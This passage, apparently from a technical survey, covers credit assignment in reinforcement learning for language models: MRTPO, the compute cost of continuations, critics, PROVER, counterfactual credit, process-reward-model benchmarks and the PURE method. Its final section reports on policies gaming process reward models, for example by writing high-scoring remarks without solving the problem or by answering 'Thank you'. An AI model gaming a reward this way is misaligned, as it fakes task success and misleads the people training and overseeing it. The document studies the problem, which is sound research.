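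Zhai and colleagues' method, MRTPO, divides each reward's advantage among the tokens separately. It replays the response with the information behind all the rewards, such as the format rules, any error message and the correct query, and then replays it with the information for one reward left out at a time. Tokens whose predictions change get more of that reward's advantage, according to the relevance rule from the 17 × 24 example.

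Suppose that a query is well formatted and runs, but uses "≥" where it needs ">". If the three advantages are +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, uniform credit gives every token +0.5, including the wrong operator. If the operator has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, it gets 0.25 + 0.25 − 1.5 = −1.0. No weight is negative, but the total changes sign because the rewards disagree. (The method also limits how much credit can move when several rewards concentrate on the same tokens.)

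The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The tool-calling figures are for the "live" part of the benchmark, which draws on user requests.

| Task | Model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 65.4 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Following instructions | Qwen3-4B | 61.1 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 | 56.7 | 57.4 |
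| Calling tools | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.8 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| Calling tools | Qwen2.5-3B | 69.3 | 68.9 | 69.6 |

*CoRT*, which uses one set of weights for the combined reward, averaged 60.8 and 56.4 per cent on the instruction tasks, slightly below GRPO. MRTPO's average gains over GDPO were smaller on the instruction benchmarks (1.2 and 0.7 points), where each prompt had 5 to 13 rewards, than on SQL (1.3 and 1.6 points), which had three. These averages do not support Zhai and colleagues' claim that MRTPO's advantage grows with the number of rewards, although it did gain 2.4 and 3.2 points on one instruction benchmark, IFBench.

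The effect on learning speed was clearer. After 10 training steps on tool calls, the smaller model used the required format in 97 per cent of test cases with MRTPO, 4 per cent with GRPO and 2 per cent with GDPO.

On SQL with the 7-billion-parameter model, shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response lowered the average from 73.2 to 71.0 per cent, slightly below GDPO, so the weights have to fall on the right tokens. Using one replay for all the rewards together, so that they shared one set of weights, gave 72.6 per cent, which keeps most of the gain over GDPO.

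The researchers could also check some locations directly. If an instruction requires a certain closing phrase, the checker reads only that phrase. In Qwen2.5-7B's compliant responses, the phrase made up 4 per cent of the tokens and received 40 per cent of the measured change. MRTPO needs no extra samples, but replaying responses made each training step take 10 to 20 per cent longer than with GDPO.

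### Likelihood and contribution to success

The policy can be uncertain about a token, or a hint can sharply change the token's probability, even when the token doesn't affect the result. If the hint is a worked solution that begins a line with "So" where the policy wrote "Thus", it may sharply lower the probability of "Thus", although either word would do. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* reports that large likelihood shifts often fall on such interchangeable wording and don't reliably indicate the right direction for the update. *CriPO* (2026), which also compares predictions under different contexts, found that its teacher picked out facts and numbers but also formatting, connectives and function words.

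The usual reply is that a weighting can help without identifying causes. If the weighting depends only on the text before each token, the outcome still determines which tokens become more likely, and the weighting changes only how much each position contributes. Concentrating the update on positions where the policy has several plausible next tokens can then reduce noise. Zhai and colleagues' shuffled weights and Lou and colleagues' random weights both did worse than the targeted versions, so the probabilities contain useful information about where to concentrate the update.

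But the methods use that information in opposite ways. GCPO and MRTPO give more credit to tokens that respond strongly to a change of context. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* gives such tokens less, and also reports consistent gains over GRPO. These results come from different models, tasks and hints, so each rule could work in its own setting. Applying both rules to the same rollouts would show whether the direction of the weighting matters. To show that a token caused the result, a researcher would have to change it and sample new continuations.

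## Does finer credit train better models for the same compute?

Sampling continuations to evaluate a rollout can take many times as much compute as generating the rollout. A method that does this can therefore improve every update and still train a worse model for the same compute, because it makes fewer updates.

In a fair test, both methods start from the same model, use the same training problems and checker, and are tuned with equal effort. The test counts every token that either method generates, including discarded text. It also repeats the training with several random seeds, because the gains are often only a point or two. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw one gain over six seeds on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but it did not recur over eighteen new seeds.

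Methods that use the same number of tokens can take different amounts of computing time. Software can generate many continuations in parallel fairly efficiently, while training on a token takes more work. A method that generates text only to score it therefore takes less time per token than one that trains on everything it generates, so a comparison should report both tokens and computing time.

### What continuations cost

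Suppose a trainer samples eight rollouts with an average length of L tokens and ten steps each, and draws nine continuations at every step, as VinePPO does by default. A continuation is about half as long as a full response on average, so the total is

8L + 8 × 10 × 9 × L/2 = 8L + 360L = 368L

This is 46 times the 8L tokens of eight plain rollouts. One prompt takes 184,000 tokens instead of 4,000 when responses are 500 tokens long, and about 8.5 million instead of 184,000 when they are 23,000 tokens long.

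The same compute could generate a group of 368 rollouts for one prompt, or eight rollouts for each of 46 prompts. If the policy solves a prompt 1 per cent of the time, a group of eight has a 92 per cent chance of containing no success, and a group of 368 has a 2.5 per cent chance. The 720 continuations would usually include a success too, but VinePPO doesn't train on them.

For the same compute, extra rollouts also reduce noise more than continuations do. If a step leaves the chance of success unchanged at p, its weight under uniform credit has a variance of p(1 − p). With K continuations sampled before the step and K after it, the variance is 2p(1 − p)/K, which is smaller by a factor of K/2. Nine continuations at each point reduce the variance by a factor of 4.5, whereas using the same compute for 46 times as many rollouts would reduce the variance of the average update by a factor of 46.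 A larger K doesn't change this much, because compute rises by a factor of about 5K while the variance falls by a factor of K/2.

This rough calculation covers only a step that makes no difference, and it leaves out the compute needed to train on the extra rollouts. But it suggests that continuations have to be few, well placed or reusable to justify the tokens they use. Samanta and colleagues reuse the continuations from their restarts to train the policy, which let them compare SRPO with GRPO at about eight rollouts per prompt.

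### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

Singh and colleagues measured the trade-off in 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with up to 4 billion parameters. Before each study, they recorded the main comparisons in internal plans, not in a public registry. Their main method cuts each response at five fixed positions and samples k continuations from each cut to estimate the chance of success from there. It then adds the change in estimated success across each segment to that segment's GRPO advantage. If the cuts are evenly spaced, the average continuation is half as long as a response, so k = 4 adds 5 × 4 × ½ = 10 responses' worth of text to every response. Continuations would then make up 10/11 of all tokens, and the measured share was 91 per cent.

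Each run trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, with a budget of 12.25 million generated tokens. Plain GRPO made 584 updates with this budget, and the continuation method with k = 4 made 50. At the same number of updates, the continuation method scored 1.5 points higher than plain GRPO. The table gives the difference from plain GRPO in percentage points, over twelve seeds, at equal tokens and at equal training time.

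| Continuations per cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The gap narrows at equal time because plain GRPO took 0.43 hours on an H200 GPU to use up the token budget, while the k = 4 method took only 0.14. Fewer continuations did better on both measures. Sampling noise in the continuations made up only 4 per cent of the mean squared size of the k = 4 update, so drawing four instead of one made the credit only slightly more accurate. At equal tokens, the k = 4 method also trailed on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, by 8.0, 9.1 and 10.0 points respectively, with three seeds each.

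A further study allowed longer responses and gave four versions as much training time as plain GRPO needed to use up its tokens. The version with k = 4 ended 3.3 points behind plain GRPO. The version with k = 1 ended 1.1 points behind, a difference within the range of chance. A version modelled on VinePPO, which uses the changes in estimated success as the whole advantage and makes four updates from each batch, also ended 1.1 points behind. The fourth version, which trained on the continuations as well as the rollouts, ended 5.2 points behind because its updates were larger and took up 78 per cent of its training time.

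A critic can estimate credit within a response without generating continuations. Singh and colleagues fitted a simple critic to the policy's internal representations, using earlier rollouts, and tested it on 24 seeds. At equal tokens, models trained with the critic only as a baseline scored 0.7 points higher than those trained with plain GRPO. Models trained with credit based on changes in the critic's predictions scored 0.4 points lower than plain GRPO, a difference that could be due to chance. Fitting the critic added nearly a quarter to the training time. At equal training time, the baseline version scored 0.7 points below plain GRPO and the credit version 1.2 points below.

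The team also checked whether a cheaper test could have predicted these results. For an update u and a separately estimated gradient of accuracy h, they computed

efficiency = (average of u · h)² / (average of |u|²)

which is proportional to the best expected gain from one small step. By this measure the k = 4 method was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. The per-token figures put the three continuation methods in the right order. When the researchers used them to forecast final accuracy, however, the forecasts were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for all five methods they checked, including the two critics. An error of that size would hide most of the gains that published methods claim.

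These experiments are strong evidence against frequent continuations in short mathematics problems, and weaker evidence about anything else. Responses in the main tests were limited to 380 tokens. At the start of training, 73 per cent of them hit the limit, so every run partly learned to finish in time. With a limit of 768 tokens, the k = 4 method's deficit at equal tokens fell to 6.6 points. Singh and colleagues also describe their versions as adaptations of published methods, not reproductions. For example, Kazemnejad and colleagues started from models they had already fine-tuned on the task, and placed their continuations at the ends of reasoning steps.

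Another weakness is tuning, since most runs used the same learning rate for every method. A less noisy update may tolerate a larger step, and a method that gets only 50 updates has more need of one. A learning rate ten times higher damaged every method over the full budget, but the continuation methods might have done better with a rate in between.

### Other uses of the same budget

A trainer could also use compute to choose better prompts. Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate prompts for each update, used a simple critic to predict the policy's success rate on each, and trained on the six with predictions closest to one half, plus two chosen at random. Scoring the candidates generates no tokens. At equal tokens, this method raised accuracy over plain GRPO by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.8 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At equal time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5. A control that chose eight of the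 same 24 candidates at random did no better than GRPO, so the gain came from the choice of prompts.

The other four models showed no significant gain on the same pool of problems. At the usual learning rate, the filter raised the share of groups with both successes and failures by 8 to 19 points in every setting, but accuracy did not rise most in the settings where that share rose most. Whether the policy would fail on most of the candidates was a better predictor of a gain. The team formed this rule after seeing the first results, then used it to make six new predictions, five of which held. Four of those five predicted no gain, which was the more common result anyway.

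*DAPO*'s filter, which generates groups and then discards those with equal rewards, lost 1.8 points in the same framework, although *DAPO* had reported its largest single gain from it. The results don't conflict, because Singh and colleagues counted the discarded groups toward the token budget and *DAPO*'s comparison across runs did not.

Even the successful prompt filter did little better than plain GRPO with a simple change to the learning rate. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the rate raised plain GRPO's accuracy by 1.9 points, as much as the filter did. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, doubling the constant rate lowered accuracy, but starting at the doubled rate and decaying it to zero brought plain GRPO within half a point of the filter. Training Qwen3-0.6B for twice the budget also shrank the filter's lead over plain GRPO from 1.9 points to 0.5.

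Many claimed gains from finer credit are about this size, so how well the baseline is tuned can decide the result. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple method without a critic, combined with two existing techniques, consistently did better than both GRPO and *DAPO*. A new credit rule that beats default GRPO may therefore still lose to well-chosen ordinary settings.

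### What published comparisons report

Zhang read 42 papers on credit assignment in full and recorded what each one reported about its experiments.

| Item | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that scores whole rollouts | 40 |
| Same model, data and budget | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| Test that isolates the credit component | 39 |
| Overhead of assigning credit | 21 with a figure, 2 with an indirect figure, 12 in words only, 6 not at all |
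| Uncertainty | 10 from repeated training, 7 from repeated evaluation only, 21 not at all |

A few papers fell into smaller categories that the table omits. Nearly all the papers isolated the credit component, but fewer than half fully matched the budget and fewer than a quarter repeated the training. Evaluating one trained model repeatedly does not measure the variation between training runs. Only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training, compared with 9 of the 27 on agents and groups of agents.

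The sample limits what these counts can show. The 42 papers are a fixed, non-random subset of the 56 core methods that Zhang had collected by the end of July 2026, and he calls his search structured but not systematic. Some judgments were debatable, and the 88.5 per cent agreement he reports between two independent readers is for a different set of labels. Researchers may also have done things that their papers didn't report. And "the same budget" can leave out the main use of compute, as when Kazemnejad and colleagues matched the number of rollouts per question without counting continuations.

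*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes a useful control for isolating the effect of the credit component, a version of GRPO that multiplies each token's advantage by a random number between 0 and 1. If a method's chosen weights do no better than random ones, choosing where to place them adds nothing. Because the random weights average one half, the researcher also has to check that the smaller updates don't explain the difference. Methods that only reweight tokens generate no extra ones, so this kind of control matters more for them than the token count.

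Comparisons by researchers who aren't promoting a credit method of their own are harder to find, and they are small. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with five rollouts per prompt. Accuracy was 63.7 per cent when they rewarded the share of steps that matched a reference solution, and 53.8 per cent when they rewarded the final answer. They averaged the step scores into one number per response, and GRPO gave that number to every token, so the experiment doesn't test credit within the response. It does show that a more informative reward can help a very small model.

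The same study mixed the two rewards in different proportions. Accuracy was 61.1 per cent with nine parts process reward to one part outcome reward, 57.4 with equal parts, and 49.3 with one part to nine, which is lower than with the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflicted, but they give only one result per setting, so variation between training runs could also explain the low result.

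*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a study of conversation-like reasoning, includes a comparison of PPO and GRPO. After 250 steps of training Qwen2.5-3B on an arithmetic puzzle, the two methods had nearly equal rewards, 0.567 for PPO and 0.575 for GRPO. These figures don't measure how much compute each method used.

There is little evidence from larger models. In a separate set of experiments that matched the number of updates, Singh and colleagues did 43 runs on Qwen2.5-7B, and no setting with finer rewards beat the average gain from outcome rewards. Pilot runs on Phi-4 were positive, but each used only one seed. VAPO and DAPO used a 32-billion-parameter model, but they differ in more than the critic. The best-controlled results come from models much smaller than those that developers release.

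### Longer tasks

The argument for finer credit should be stronger when a task takes many turns. Zhang estimates that with a reward of 1 or 0, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than in a single-turn task. He reasons that every action receives the same noisy outcome, so the total noise grows with the number of actions.

A short derivation shows when the estimate holds. Suppose that only the policy's own choices affect the result. The advantages in a rollout then add up to the reward minus its expected value, and each advantage averages zero given everything before it. The products of different advantages therefore cancel on average when the sum is squared, which leaves

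variance of R = average of (A₁² + A₂² + … + A_T²)

For a success rate of one half, the left side is 0.25. If 100 turns matter equally, the average squared advantage of a turn is 0.0025, so its typical effect is 0.05. Uniform credit gives the turn a weight of +0.5 or −0.5. The signal-to-noise ratio is thus 1/10, or 1/100 when squared, and the squared ratio determines how many rollouts a trainer needs.

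But turns seldom matter equally. If five of the 100 decide the outcome, those five have a typical effect of about 0.22 each, and the squared ratio for them is 1/5. The number of consequential decisions therefore matters more than the number of turns. A single-turn response can also contain many such decisions, so treating it as one action exaggerates the contrast. Chance events in the environment widen the contrast, because they add to the variance of the reward without adding to any action's advantage. The factor of 100 is a reasonable guess for one special case, rather than a measurement of agents.

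Wei and colleagues measured how noise grows with episode length in two simulated control tasks. When they lengthened episodes from 5 actions to 200, a factor of 40, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in the pendulum task (a factor of about 41) and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah, a running-robot task (a factor of 28). Growth roughly in proportion to length is therefore realistic. They also prove that the noise scale can grow no faster than in proportion to length if the total reward stays between 0 and 1, the typical size of each action's gradient has a fixed limit, and the true gradient doesn't shrink as episodes get longer. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, PPO still led GRPO at 65,536 rollouts per update, except when PPO relied heavily on its critic.

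The language-model runs show the same pattern, but less sharply. For agents that work in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512 rollouts, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours rather than 342. With 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO while using 18 to 29 per cent less compute. So the critic saved compute only when rollouts were scarce. On single-turn mathematics, GRPO had caught up by 256 to 1,024 rollouts. Going from there to 2,048 is an increase of two to eight times, much less than a factor of 100, although the tasks also used different models and each terminal setting had a single run. The critics were also given the hidden tests and the target state, which would be unavailable in many real tasks.

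Continuations may work better for agents if the trainer uses them sparingly. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called PROVER. A judge model compares a successful rollout with failed ones and picks a segment of up to four turns that may have led to the success. The trainer restores the environment to its state before the segment and samples eight continuations, then does the same from the state after it. If the success rate is higher after the segment, the trainer gives the segment's tokens a bonus equal to the increase.

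PROVER does this once per group, and only when at least one rollout succeeded but fewer than half did. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it generated 2 to 17 per cent more tokens per update than GRPO. The table gives success rates, in per cent, averaged over ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task with a search tool.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
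| GRPO with extra rollouts | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| SPO-tree | 42.4 | 60.4 |
| SPO-chain | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| CriticSearch, in which a judge labels each action | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The control in the second row used as many additional rollouts as PROVER but kept uniform credit, and it did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO. This is direct evidence that more rollouts can't always replace better credit. However, every method made 100 updates, so the control had larger batches but no additional updates. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, GRPO did well because the saved tokens were used for more updates. PROVER's updates took 10 per cent longer than GRPO's on ALFWorld and 62 per cent longer on the search task. Giving GRPO that extra time for more updates would be a stronger test.

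The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, also brings in outside knowledge. When Jung and colleagues replaced the judge's chosen segment with a random one but kept the continuations, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.7 per cent, no better than GRPO. Continuations were useful only at points the judge had picked. A smaller judge with 9 billion parameters gave 62.8 per cent, so the method doesn't depend on a frontier model, although even this judge is larger than the policy. The reported spread comes from three evaluations of each trained model and does not include variation between training runs.

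The table also shows how the older methods performed when another team tested them. In its original experiments, GiGPO beat GRPO by 9 to 13 points on ALFWorld and WebShop. Here it beat GRPO by 1.7 and 3.2 points on ALFWorld with the two models. On WebShop, it scored 2.1 points higher than GRPO with the smaller model and 4.8 points lower with the larger. The newer models had less room to improve on ALFWorld, where GRPO already reached 84 and 94 per cent. A team testing its own method also has less reason to tune competing methods.

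On long tasks, the measured benefit of finer credit can also depend on which checkpoints are compared. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) reports that GRPO agents often reach a useful policy and then get much worse, as they did in two puzzle games and WebShop. The paper's rule for weighting tokens within a rollout prevented the decline or helped the agent recover. Comparing the runs at the final update would therefore show a larger benefit from the rule than comparing each run's best checkpoint. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first measures how stable training is and the second measures how good a policy it can find.

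Zhang conjectured that, for a fixed compute budget, extra rollouts help more on short tasks and finer credit helps more on long ones. The later experiments fit that pattern. But no study has varied the length of a language-model task while keeping the model, the kind of problem and the compute fixed, so task length may not be the reason for the pattern.

### What developers' choices can show

According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek-R1. They cite lower memory use and simpler software without a critic, and the unreliability of critics' value estimates. Only the last reason concerns the quality of credit, and it applies to learned critics, not to every way of assigning credit within a response.

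Adoption is weak evidence for other reasons too. A developer that chooses GRPO may never have tested the alternative with the same compute, and good software and known settings give others a practical reason to copy a widely used method. Published recipes can also conflict. *DAPO* and *VAPO* share several authors and appeared in the same year, but only VAPO relies on a critic.

The number of rollouts per update also matters. Wei and colleagues note that the strong results reported for VAPO and SAO, a newer method that also uses a critic, came from batches of 512 and 128 rollouts respectively. Critics still helped at those sizes in some of the group's own experiments. In the group's terminal runs, generating rollouts took about 80 per cent of GRPO's GPU time, not counting the sandboxes in which the agents worked. A developer may reasonably drop the critic if it can generate thousands of rollouts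 per update, but may have good reason to keep it if its agents need an hour per attempt.

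## Do credit scores find the real cause, and survive training?

Finer credit has two possible problems besides the resources it requires. A step's score may not measure what the step contributed to the result, and a score that is accurate at first may become inaccurate once a policy is trained to raise it.

### Credit depends on the alternative

To say that the slip in 17 × 24 lowered the chance of success is to make a claim about what would have happened without it. Zhang's survey turns such claims into a definition. Take a step a and a replacement a′, which comes from some stated distribution q. Then fix a procedure ρ for everything that follows: who continues the response, how far they may go, and what checks the answer. The credit of the step is

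Δ(q, ρ) = average of (reward with a − reward with a′)

where both versions start from the same state. The table applies this to the slip, "17 × 4 = 58". The first row uses the chances of success from the earlier example, and the other rows add more invented ones.

| Replacement for the slip | Who continues | Success with the slip | Success with the replacement | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the policy would write | The policy | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
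| The correct product, 68 | The policy | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Another wrong product, 78 | The policy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Whatever the policy would write | A model that rechecks every line | 0.97 | 0.99 | −0.02 |

Only the first row gives the advantage that the policy gradient requires. If the policy both supplies the replacement and continues from it, the average reward with the replacement is the value V(s), so the credit is Q(s, a) − V(s). The other rows measure different things about the same slip, so two methods can give a step different credit and both be correct.

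### What a rerun can establish

Zhang states a proposition giving conditions under which an experiment can measure this quantity. The researcher restores the state just before the step, continues the rollout once with the step and once with the replacement, and treats both branches alike afterwards. The average difference in reward over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of the credit. The two branches may use the same random numbers or separate ones, which affects the noise in the estimate but not its expected value.

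The restored state has to include everything that affects the result. For a mathematics problem, that is little more than the text so far. For an agent, it also includes files, open sessions and database contents, and feeding the conversation back to the model restores none of these.

Often researchers cannot restore the state and have only logs of what agents read, what they did and what rewards they received. Comparing the logged outcomes of two actions is still valid if, among rollouts in the same recorded state, both actions occur and the choice of action is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Zhang's second proposition shows that without such conditions, even the sign of the credit can be impossible to determine.

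The proof uses a hidden coin. The text before the action is always the same. If the coin lands heads, the agent takes action 1, and if it lands tails, the agent takes action 0. The reward is 1 every time. Two different worlds fit these observations:

| Coin | Action taken | Reward | Reward the other action would have earned, world A | Same, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
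| Tails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, action 1 always succeeds and action 0 succeeds only after tails. Their average success rates are 1 and 0.5, so choosing action 1 over action 0 has a credit of +0.5. In world B, action 0 always succeeds and action 1 succeeds only after heads, so the credit is −0.5. The two worlds produce identical logs, so collecting more of them would not help to tell the worlds apart. A researcher who could restore the state after heads and force action 0 could tell which world it was in one trial.

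The example works only if the action is correlated with the hidden coin. A policy in training that sees only the text can't choose its actions this way, because it samples each token using random numbers unrelated to the hidden state. If the log keeps everything the policy read, the first condition holds and comparing different actions after the same text is sound, though identical texts are rare, so there are few such comparisons to make. The comparison can mislead when it omits something the policy saw, as GiGPO's does when it pools visits to the same room regardless of how much of the task is already done.

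### Noise from replaying text

Methods such as VinePPO restore a state by feeding the model the text up to that point. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how closely this reproduces the original state. While a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for every token in a cache. Feeding the text back recomputes those results in larger blocks, which adds the numbers in a different order and rounds them differently. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one is chosen, after which the continuations diverge.

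Matteson studied tokens in GSM8K solutions where the model's first and second choices were nearly tied. He sampled several continuations with the chosen token and several with the runner-up, and took the difference in success rates as the token's credit. He did this three times with the same random seeds, twice resuming from the stored cache and once feeding the text back in. The table shows the percentage of tokens whose credit had a different sign (positive, zero or negative) from the first pass, excluding tokens with zero credit in every pass.

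| Model | Continuations for each version | Cache resumed again | Text fed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 15.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 10.4 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 23.0 | 36.8 |
| A 7B model trained with GRPO | 4 | 9.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 20.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with order-independent arithmetic | 4 | 0 | 0 |

For the last row, the software added numbers in the same order no matter how the work was batched. All three passes then agreed exactly, so rounding explains the effect, at least in that setting.

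Most of the changes were between zero and a small positive or negative credit. In the first row, only 3.9 per cent of the estimates changed sign. The average shift was −0.011, which is indistinguishable from zero, so an update that averages over many tokens is largely safe. Picking out individual "critical" tokens is less safe. When Matteson selected tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction, the sets chosen from the cache and from re-fed text shared 68 per cent of their combined tokens, compared with 84 per cent for two passes from the cache.

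The experiment does not compare these figures with the disagreement caused by ordinary sampling. A trainer normally draws new random numbers for every continuation, and that alone causes more disagreement. If a token makes no difference and both versions succeed half the time, two independent estimates with four continuations per version would differ in sign about 66 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent leaving out cases where both are zero. Replay noise is therefore no reason to distrust training on averages of continuations, but Matteson is right that estimates from so few continuations are weak evidence about any single token. He develops a tool for saving and resuming model states, though his first recommendation is the order-independent arithmetic, which another group built.

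### How well step judges find errors

A PRM gives a verdict without rerunning anything. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests such verdicts on 3,400 solutions from four sets of problems, from grade-school to olympiad level. People marked the earliest error in each solution, and the model has to name that step or declare the whole solution correct. The score, F1, combines the accuracy a on flawed solutions with the accuracy b on sound ones:

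F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that approves everything has a = 0 and so an F1 of zero.

Alibaba's Qwen team used the benchmark to compare ways of labelling the training data. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on each kind of label and obtained these F1 scores:

| Source of the labels | Training solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
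|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels did best despite having the least data, and its lead was widest on the hardest problems, even though the labels covered only MATH solutions. Labels from continuations can miss errors that the model recovers from, and can mark a sound step as wrong because the model fails after it. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the team's own continuations approved only 41 per cent of the fully correct solutions. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's data approved 94 per cent, but located only 7 per cent of the errors.

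The order reversed when the same PRMs were used to choose the best of eight solutions. The PRM trained on the team's continuation labels chose right answers 65.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 for the judge's labels and 64.9 for the human ones. The differences are small, and a majority vote over the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2. The reversal still makes sense, because continuations estimate the chance of success, which helps in choosing answers, while people marked correctness, which is what the benchmark tests. A low F1 is therefore strong evidence against using continuation labels to find mistakes, but weaker evidence against using continuations to estimate advantages.

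Zhang and colleagues improved the labels by keeping only the solutions in which the continuations and the judge model placed the error at the same step. This left about 40 per cent of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Progress since then has been uneven. The method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) beat an ordinary supervised PRM by 9.2 per cent in the same set-up, but the PRM that the Qwen team released in January 2025 still had the best overall result. A PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1. General models that write critiques are the main alternative. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), they often did better than existing PRMs in the benchmark's first tests. General models have improved greatly since, so those results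 probably understate what current models can do.

### Scoring a response by its worst step

The solutions in these benchmarks were not written to get a high score from the PRM. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the benchmarks therefore don't test how a PRM behaves when solutions are optimised against its score, as in reinforcement learning.

Summing step scores, as *DeepSeekMath*'s process-supervised variant of GRPO does, rewards padding, but using the lowest score does not. Suppose a judge scores four steps 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and the second step contains an error. Adding three safe steps that each score 0.9 raises the sum from 2.8 to 5.5. The minimum stays at 0.1, and the policy can raise it only by fixing or avoiding the error.

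*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method, PURE, on this difference. PURE finds the step with the lowest score, gives that score to it and every step before it, and gives 0 to every step after it.

| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | PURE's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 (error) | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

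With scores between 0 and 1, the error gets a higher return than the sound steps that follow it. Cheng and colleagues avoid this because their PRM gives errors negative scores. With −0.8 in place of 0.1, the returns are −0.8, −0.8, 0 and 0. The first step still gets −0.8 although it is correct, whereas VPPO was designed to protect such steps.

To get this result from ordinary training code, PURE changes the scores before adding them up:

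new score of step i = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

When T is small, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. At the paper's setting of T = 0.1, the four scores in the example add up to 0.101, and the three safe steps raise the total only to 0.102.

PURE's rule is not the exact policy gradient for the minimum step score. If the fourth step had scored −0.9 after an earlier error at −0.8, the minimum would have fallen by 0.1, but that step's own return would have fallen by 0.9, from 0 to −0.9. The argument for PURE therefore depends on how well it works in training.

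### What happened when PURE trained models

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. One version of the method used only the PRM, another only checked final answers, and a third used the PRM throughout and also checked the final answers to a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

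| Model | Untrained | Answer check only | PRM only | PRM and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The versions with the PRM reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30 per cent of the steps that the answer check needed. When the researchers summed the scores instead, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to around 30, well below the untrained model's.

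The best result depends heavily on one benchmark. On AMC23, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.5 per cent with the mixed rewards and 60.0 with either the PRM or the answer check alone. Without AMC23, its averages are 46.0 with the mixed rewards, 45.4 with the PRM and 45.3 with the answer check.

The table also reports only each run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't show what happened later in training. When the PRM was the only reward, the policy began to exploit it around step 270, and the PRM's scores rose while final-answer accuracy dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their experiments with the PRM alone and consider it inevitable with current PRMs.

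The PURE paper describes three ways policies exploited the scores. With summed scores, the policy learned to write high-scoring remarks about how to approach the problem without solving it. With a baseline that penalised responses for having many steps, the policy wrote its whole response as one long step. Even with PURE's own settings, the policy eventually answered "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing at all. A PRM of this kind scores each step from the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets a good score whether or not a solution follows. Checking some final answers prevented this third exploit, because an empty response fails the check.

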